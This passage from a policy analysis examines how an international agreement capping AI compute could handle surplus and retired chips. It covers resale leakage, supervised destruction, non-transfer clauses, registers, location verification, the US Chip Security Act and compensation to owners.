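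Old chips would also matter more if the agreement restricted new supply. Scher and colleagues' draft would allow limits on annual production, set high enough to replace aging chips and permit modest growth. Together with a near-ban on sales to non-members, these limits would leave outsiders with smuggled chips and whatever they could make themselves. Huawei, the only Chinese supplier in Voronoi's chart, shipped 132,000 H100-equivalents in the fourth quarter of 2025. For a buyer limited to such sources, the surplus A100s would provide more compute than three months of Huawei's output.

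But a production limit would also shrink the surplus. The companies in the example can release their A100s only if they can get B200s to replace them, and with fewer new chips on sale, more owners would keep their old ones. Harmful leakage is most likely when new chips are plentiful inside the agreement and very scarce outside it. Members would then keep replacing their chips, and outsiders would pay high prices for the ones members discarded.

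Most of the evidence on black-market demand for AI chips comes from China, which may be a poor guide to what outsiders would pay. Scher and colleagues propose an agreement founded by the United States and China, and they expect nearly all other states to join. The remaining outsiders would probably have less money, less electricity and fewer engineers than China, so they could buy and run fewer chips. Even a small group of holdouts, however, could include the states that other governments most want to keep from building advanced AI.

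### Could sharing old chips draw states into the agreement?

Members could also offer surplus chips to states that agree to join. This would resemble NATO's cascading more than an open sale would, because the recipient would accept a ceiling and inspections along with the equipment. Members would get some use out of chips they could no longer keep, and the new member could run its own AI systems.

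Two existing proposals treat access to chips as a reward for joining an international agreement. Belfield describes a "Secure Chips Agreement", modeled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which members could import advanced chips only if they met international safeguards. Scher and colleagues' draft would let members trade chips with one another, subject to tracking, and use them without fear that other states would intervene. Neither proposal sets aside old chips for new members.

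If the members divided the 500,000 A100s equally among 50 joining states, each state would get 10,000 chips, worth $70 million to $95 million at the used prices quoted earlier, and would need about 8 megawatts to run them. That would be a substantial gift to a country with no large data center, provided it could pay for the building, staff and repairs. But companies own the chips, and buying them all at those prices would cost governments $3.5 billion to $4.75 billion.

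Belfield's reasoning suggests that a gift of A100s would give members less lasting influence than access to the newest chips does. A developer has to keep buying new chips, and suppliers can stop selling to a state that breaks the rules, but a gift gives the recipient most of the benefit at once. Members would keep some influence if they promised more chips with each generation or controlled spare parts.

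The recipient might also take the chips and then leave the agreement. Scher and colleagues worry about this mainly with chipmaking equipment, which could keep a country supplied for many years. They are less concerned about chips because they expect them to last only a few years, but CoreWeave's contract suggests that chips may last longer. In 90 days, 10,000 A100s could perform nearly ten times as many operations as Scher and colleagues' limit on a single training run allows. Shared chips would therefore need the same monitoring as any others.

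Some governments might find an offer of retired chips insulting. Belfield expects critics to compare a chip agreement to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which divides states into those that may have nuclear weapons and those that may not. Giving new members only the chips that richer members have discarded could reinforce that complaint. It could also reward states for refusing to join until they were offered chips.

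Members could instead keep the old chips in their own data centers and give new members free or cheap remote access. No chips would have to cross a border, and the owner could cut off a state that left the agreement. But a new member that wants AI systems no foreign power can switch off might prefer 10,000 old chips of its own.

Either offer would appeal mainly to states that cannot easily get computing power elsewhere. A state that can buy B200s on the open market, or rent them from a company outside the agreement, has little reason to accept inspections in return for A100s.

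## How could an agreement keep surplus chips from outsiders?

An agreement could require owners to destroy surplus chips under supervision, forbid members to pass them to outsiders, allow transfers only between members, or keep the chips in guarded storage. All four options depend on knowing where the chips are, which requires a register and a way to check it. The most detailed draft, by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, uses elements of all four but monitors the smallest sets of chips only loosely.

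### Supervised destruction

The CFE Treaty's protocol on reductions listed the permitted ways to destroy each type of weapon. A state could cut a tank apart, blow it up, deform it or smash it, and had to let inspectors from other members watch.

An AI chip is much easier to destroy than a tank, but it is hard to prove that the object in the shredder is the chip on the list. Prosecutors in the Supermicro case allege that stickers were swapped, and the same trick could be used to fake a chip's destruction. It would be safer for inspectors to switch on each chip, run a short test and read the identity stored in its circuits, then watch it being destroyed. That takes time and technicians, and it doesn't work for chips that no longer turn on.

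An agreement therefore needs to cover dead chips too. At annual failure rates of 6 to 9 percent, the owner of 100,000 chips could honestly report 6,000 to 9,000 failures a year. If nobody examined the dead chips, the owner could report some working chips as failed and sell them. Even broken chips have some value, because shops in Shenzhen repair them.

The main cost of shredding the chips is their resale value. At the used prices quoted earlier, 500,000 A100s are worth $3.5 billion to $4.75 billion and 500,000 H100s are worth $8 billion to $13.5 billion. Members also could not bring the chips back if they later raised the cap.

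### A non-transfer clause

A non-transfer clause costs owners less, because they keep their chips and can still sell them at home. Article XVIII of the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty could serve as a model for the wording. It forbade Britain, France, Italy, Japan and the United States to give, sell or otherwise transfer a warship in a way that let it join a foreign navy. The ban included the navies of other members, so a country with too many battleships could not pass the extra ones to an ally.

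In Article I of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the nuclear-weapon states promise not to transfer nuclear weapons "to any recipient whatsoever", directly or indirectly. "Recipient" covers companies and armed groups as well as states, and "indirectly" covers sales through a middleman. Both words would be useful in a chip agreement, since chips usually reach restricted buyers through dealers in other countries.

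Those treaties dealt with weapons that governments owned. Companies own most AI chips, so each member would have to pass a law that binds its companies, as the United States did to carry out the Chemical Weapons Convention. The law would also need to define "transfer" broadly enough to cover more than sales, such as when a company ships chips to its own data center in an uncapped country or a borrower hands them over to a foreign lender.

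A non-transfer clause leaves working chips with owners who could earn more by breaking it. It would also cut off the legal supply, which would raise the price outsiders will pay. US export controls already work much like a non-transfer clause aimed at China, and smugglers probably still moved several hundred thousand H100-equivalents there.

### Transfers between members

An agreement could let owners sell surplus chips to buyers in other member states, which would count the chips under their own caps, much as NATO states did with tanks. Under a capacity cap, if a company in one member state sells 10,000 A100s to a buyer in another, the first state's total falls by about 3,150 H100-equivalents and the second's rises by the same amount. The members stay within their combined limit, the seller gets paid, and the chips stay in use.

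As with NATO's tanks, a recipient with no room under its cap would have to retire other chips first.

The rules would also have to say who counts a chip during shipment. If the sender stops counting chips when their container leaves port and the recipient starts only when the servers are running, neither will count those chips for weeks. The sender could avoid this gap by counting the chips until the recipient confirms their serial numbers.

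The greater risk is a recipient that has weak customs controls or later leaves the agreement. Selling to such a recipient would delay outsiders' access to the chips but not prevent it. Checking each recipient before large transfers would reduce this risk, but it would also slow sales and lead to political bargaining over which members to trust.

### Monitored storage

Owners who expect the cap to rise may prefer to store their chips. Seals and cameras are a well-established way to monitor storage, and the International Atomic Energy Agency relies on more than 23,000 seals and over 1,400 surveillance cameras at nuclear sites. Space would not be a serious problem, since 500,000 A100s would fit into about 1,600 shipping containers even if packed no more tightly than in a working container data center. Members could also use stored chips as spares and buy fewer new replacements.

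Chips in sealed storage keep their computing power, so a state that left the agreement could break the seals and install them far faster than it could build a chip industry. An agreement could partly remedy this by requiring members to store the chips away from the servers and network equipment they need, much as the Soviet Union pledged not to store weapons beyond the Urals in complete sets.

Idle chips also earn nothing while they lose value, so owners would probably soon ask for permission to sell.

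### The draft agreement on superintelligence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute is a US nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. In November 2025 its researchers published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues that earlier sections have drawn on. A technical body would run the system under a council that at first consists of the United States and China. The draft limits training runs and sets no national ceiling on chips, but its rules for tracking chips would suit a compute cap too:

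- **Register.** Within 120 days, each member submits a list of its large sets of chips, with their location, model, number, connections and, where available, serial numbers. It updates the list at least every 90 days.
- **Transfers.** A member gives at least 14 days' notice before chips change hands or move, at home or abroad, and waits for approval. Inspectors may watch.
- **Buyers.** The technical body normally approves sales to members and normally refuses sales to outsiders.
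- **Retired chips.** Broken, surplus and decommissioned chips count as working chips until the technical body certifies their destruction. Nobody may destroy chips unsupervised.
- **Parts.** Owners may not salvage or resell components from these chips without explicit permission.
- **Storage.** If inspectors cannot establish what chips are doing, the owner must switch them off and accept continuous checks that they stay off.

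The rule on retired chips closes the gap that the CFE Treaty left for equipment awaiting disposal or export. Moving a chip to a warehouse does not change its status under the agreement, and an owner must go through the technical body to get rid of it. The rule on parts makes it harder to rebuild working servers from scrapped ones.

These rules would create a lot of paperwork. If owners sold a million chips a year in lots of 100, the technical body would have to decide 10,000 applications a year, or about 40 every working day. Two weeks' notice would also delay sales that dealers often want to close quickly, though used prices rarely move enough in two weeks to ruin a sale.

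The ban on sales to outsiders is a strong presumption that allows exceptions, but the United States and China could each veto any exception the technical body wanted to make. Outsiders could still rent chips in member states, because inspectors would be monitoring those chips anyway. Scher and colleagues note that members could ban renting too if they had to.

### Could many small resales exploit the exemption?

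The draft exempts a set of chips from having to be moved to a declared site only if the set stays within 16 H100-equivalents in both speed and memory. The next table shows how many chips of one model an owner could keep in an exempt set.

| Chip | Limit by speed | Limit by memory (1,280 GB) | Chips allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100, 40 GB | 50 | 32 | 32 |
| A100, 80 GB | 50 | 16 | 16 |
| H100, 80 GB | 16 | 16 | 16 |
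| B200, 180 GB | 7 | 7 | 7 |

The exemption applies to where owners keep chips and does not cover exports. The rule on sales has no minimum size, so a university would need approval to sell even a single A100 to an outsider, and would probably not get it. Members also may not split a large set of chips into small sets to escape the rules.

Enforcement would be weaker than the text implies. Small sets of chips do not appear on the register, and members need only make "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales of those chips. Scher and colleagues considered registering every chip and every sale but decided against it. They expect few loose chips to remain once members have listed the large sets, and they count on whistleblowers to report new ones. Yet their articles require notice of "any planned transfer" and authorization for every sale. This seems to require the tracking they decided against,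 and a final treaty would have to settle whether members must do it.

A patient buyer could gather a useful number of chips through small purchases. Sixty-five lots of sixteen 80-gigabyte A100s would supply 1,040 chips, enough to reach the draft's training limit in 90 days with the right servers and network, and 625 lots would supply 10,000. Many of the shipments that C4ADS traced through Southeast Asia were probably similar in size to these lots. But moving 500,000 A100s would take 31,250 lots, so small resales are more of a threat to a low training limit than a practical way to empty the largest data centers.

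Most surplus chips would come from large sets, and their serial numbers would already be on the register. An owner who sold 16 chips out of 10,000 without reporting it would have to explain the gap at the next update. Outsiders could more easily get chips that were never in a large set, or that owners dispersed before the register opened. Nobody knows how many such chips there are. Researchers cannot trace about 4.5 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to an owner. Most of those are presumably in large data centers, but if 1 percent were in exempt sets, that would be 45,000 chips.

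Scher and colleagues suggest that members might later lower the limit from 16 H100-equivalents to 8. They also expect sets of fewer than 100 chips to be quite difficult to find, so a lower limit could create many unenforceable duties. Members could instead keep the limit at 16 and require owners of small sets only to register serial numbers and report sales. The paperwork would take a laboratory an hour or two and give investigators records to start from.

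### Following a chip through several owners

A register that can follow a used chip would need to work roughly as follows:

1. The manufacturer or current owner records the chip's model, serial number, electronic identity, owner and location.
2. Before each sale, the seller names the buyer and the destination. The buyer confirms the serial numbers on arrival.
3. Inspectors compare a random sample of the chips at each site with the register.
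4. Between inspections, an automatic check looks for chips that have moved or stopped replying.

Inspectors can check a random sample of chips instead of every one. If 1 percent of the chips at a large site are missing, a random sample of 300 register entries has a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. If only 0.1 percent are missing, inspectors need a sample of about 3,000 for the same chance. Unannounced visits work better, because an owner with warning can borrow chips or set up dummies before the inspectors arrive.

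The record of who owns a chip breaks when one seller does not report a sale. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes, for US export controls, a single body responsible for knowing where every chip should be and checking that it is there, however often the chip changes hands. That body could be the Bureau of Industry and Security, the chip designers or a trusted third party. An agreement could also hold the last registered owner responsible for a chip until the buyer confirms receipt, which would give sellers a reason to report every sale.

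### How location verification works

Satellite navigation is a poor way to find an AI chip. The signals often cannot get through data-center walls, and an owner can fake them, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* The leading alternative measures how long a chip takes to answer. A "landmark" server at a known location sends the chip a signal, the chip sends back a reply that proves its identity, and the server times the exchange. Since no signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometers in a millisecond:

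maximum distance in kilometers = 300 × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

A chip that answers a server in Kuala Lumpur in 4 milliseconds must be within 600 kilometers of it, so the chip cannot be in mainland China, about 2,000 kilometers away. A smuggler can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make the reply arrive sooner. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that this method rules out distant places without revealing the chip's exact location.

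CSET estimates that location verification is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to tell Malaysia from China, but maybe not Singapore from Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait. It also would not reveal a sale to an uncapped buyer in the same city.

The system also depends on the secret key that each chip uses to prove its identity. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* warns that someone with physical access to a chip might extract the key. A computer in Kuala Lumpur could then respond to location checks in place of a chip that had been moved elsewhere. Used chips are more exposed to this attack because each new owner has another chance to extract the key. The paper proposes identifying chips by the physical quirks of their hardware instead of by a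 key.

A smuggler can also keep the chip off the network. The check would then show that the chip was missing but not where it had gone. If the register was up to date, investigators would have the chip's last known owner and location.

### What the CSET study found

CSET compared physical inspections, inspections by mail and by video, inventory software, and several ways of locating chips electronically. It judged each on whether regulators could verify the result, how accurate and secure it was, and whether they could repeat it. Only physical inspections and timed replies passed all four tests, Jacob Feldgoise, one of the study's authors, says in an interview by Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*

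The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare costs. In every scenario, timed replies found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as physical inspections. CSET therefore recommends a central system of timed replies, with inspectors to follow up on suspicious results. An independent operator would run the servers so companies would not be checking themselves.

CSET calls the cost of such a system "feasible but non-trivial". IAPS's earlier *Location Verification for AI Chips* gave a much lower estimate of less than $1 million to set up a software-only system and run it for several years. Inspectors and an independent operator would presumably add a good deal to that.

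According to the study, location verification would likely produce leads for investigators and make smuggling more expensive, but it has serious shortcomings that have received too little attention. Feldgoise says nobody can know how much smuggling it would deter. A system that mainly produces leads is not enough by itself if a few thousand missing chips would defeat an agreement's purpose.

CSET designed its system for one government. A treaty would need an operator that both the United States and China trusted, and Chinese chips would need to support the same checks.

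### Chips already in service

Location checks can cover at least some chips that are already installed. Developers have demonstrated timed replies on H100s, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*. The method would probably use remote attestation, which lets a chip prove its identity to a distant computer. The H100 was Nvidia's first data-center GPU with confidential computing, which relies on remote attestation. A100s, which would be among the first chips to become surplus, may therefore need a weaker software check or regular inspections.

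Nvidia already has a tool of this kind, called Fleet Intelligence. It combines server data with signal delays to judge whether a chip is where it should be, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Stanciuc's *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (2026) reported on November 30 that the tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs and that Nvidia will make it mandatory for neoclouds outside the United States. Those GPUs are about 0.5 percent of the world's AI chips. Voltgrid News notes that Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement.

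The requirement stops applying to a retired chip when its owner sells it to a dealer, and the next owner may have no reason to install the software. A rule for surplus chips would have to cover the chip itself, whatever type of business owns it.

Scher and colleagues estimate that engineers need two to five more years to develop built-in monitoring that could withstand a capable state. They think owners could fit it to existing chips within one to two years if the chips were already being tracked. Until then, they see destroying chips as the only workable alternative to gathering them at sites that inspectors can visit.

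### The US Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would make location checks a legal requirement in the United States. It was close to passing in early December 2026.

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the bill in May 2025 (CSIS, *The Architecture of AI Leadership*). The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version in March 2026. In July, lawmakers moved to add it to the annual defense bill along with two other measures on chip exports (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval they needed on December 3 (Faisal 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). Congressional leaders expected to release the final text within days. Both chambers then had to pass the defense bill, as they have every year for more than half a century.

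The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the March text, which gives the department up to a year to impose the requirement on exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country. If the final text keeps that wording, the rule would apply to a used H100 when a Malaysian owner resold it. It would not apply to chips that stayed with their foreign owner or changed hands inside the United States, where several of the smuggling schemes began.

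Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that real-time tracking will not work at scale, because chips sit inside servers in complicated and often opaque installations. The industry's conduct has weakened this objection. According to Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review report, while the industry opposed the bill, Nvidia privately told Representative Bill Foster that the tracking was technically possible. Nvidia's decision to make its own tool mandatory also suggests that tracking is feasible. The Tech Policy Press article still rightly notes that a chip's location means little without knowing who is using the chip and for what.

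Tracking chips raises security concerns. Nvidia has objected to "backdoors", "kill switches" and "spyware" in its chips. Supporters reply in the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* that the bill forbids such features, but the clause they quote only bars reading the act as requiring a mechanism that hinders the chip, such as a kill switch. It does not stop a company from adding one. Buyers may be suspicious in any case. Schneier's *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (2025) reports that China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in 2025 over claims that its H20 chips contained location tracking and remote shutdown. If such fears spread, old chips without tracking could become more valuable to the buyers an agreement is most meant to exclude.

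Some owners keep their data centers off the internet for security, so the chips there can't send a timed reply. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund points out that the bill would accept regular on-site audits instead.

Rehman, a blogger who says she has no legal background, objects that the bill is too weak. She argues that it calls for "periodic" audits when only random or very short-notice visits would catch an owner who moves chips out of sight, and that a year is a long time to wait. Her point about surprise matches usual practice in nuclear inspections.

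Nvidia no longer disputes that its chips are being smuggled. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators on December 3 that he believed smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

### Who would pay for destroyed chips?

The draft's articles on chips do not specify who would compensate owners. For the United States, Scher and colleagues point to the Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment, which lets the government take private property for public use if it pays fair compensation.

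The cost to governments would depend on which option members chose. In *Andrus v. Allard* (1979), the US Supreme Court upheld a ban on selling legally acquired eagle feathers without compensating the owners, partly because they could keep the feathers. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), it ruled that the government had to pay farmers for raisins it took from them. A ban on exporting chips resembles the first case, so it would probably cost the US Treasury little. An order to hand over working chips for destruction is closer to the second, so the government might have to compensate the owners.

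Governments and owners would then disagree about the price. If members ban exports and everyone's surplus reaches the domestic market at once, a used A100 may be worth far less than the $7,000 to $9,500 it sold for in 2026. Owners would ask for the old price, or for what a foreign buyer would have paid. Many chips are also collateral for loans, so lenders would get part of the money.

Generous payments could also increase the surplus. A government that pays the full used price for every destroyed chip encourages owners to replace chips sooner, just as a strong resale market does. Under a unit cap, owners would claim payment again with each new generation of chips. Governments could limit these claims by paying only for chips that owners held when the agreement was signed.

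Owners could bear the cost themselves when they replace chips voluntarily. A member could require a company to present a destruction certificate for an old chip before installing a new one. In the earlier unit-cap example, replacing an A100 with a B200 brought in about $32,000 more a year. That would cover the A100's lost resale value in roughly three months, although the company would still have to pay for the B200.

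A cap set below current holdings is harder, because companies would lose chips and get nothing new in return. Governments would probably have to pay companies at least part of the chips' value to get their consent. Under the CFE Treaty, each state generally paid for its own reductions. The same rule for chips would place most of the cost on the United States, where the largest owners are based. A common fund could help poorer members, who might otherwise find it cheaper to let their chips leave the country.
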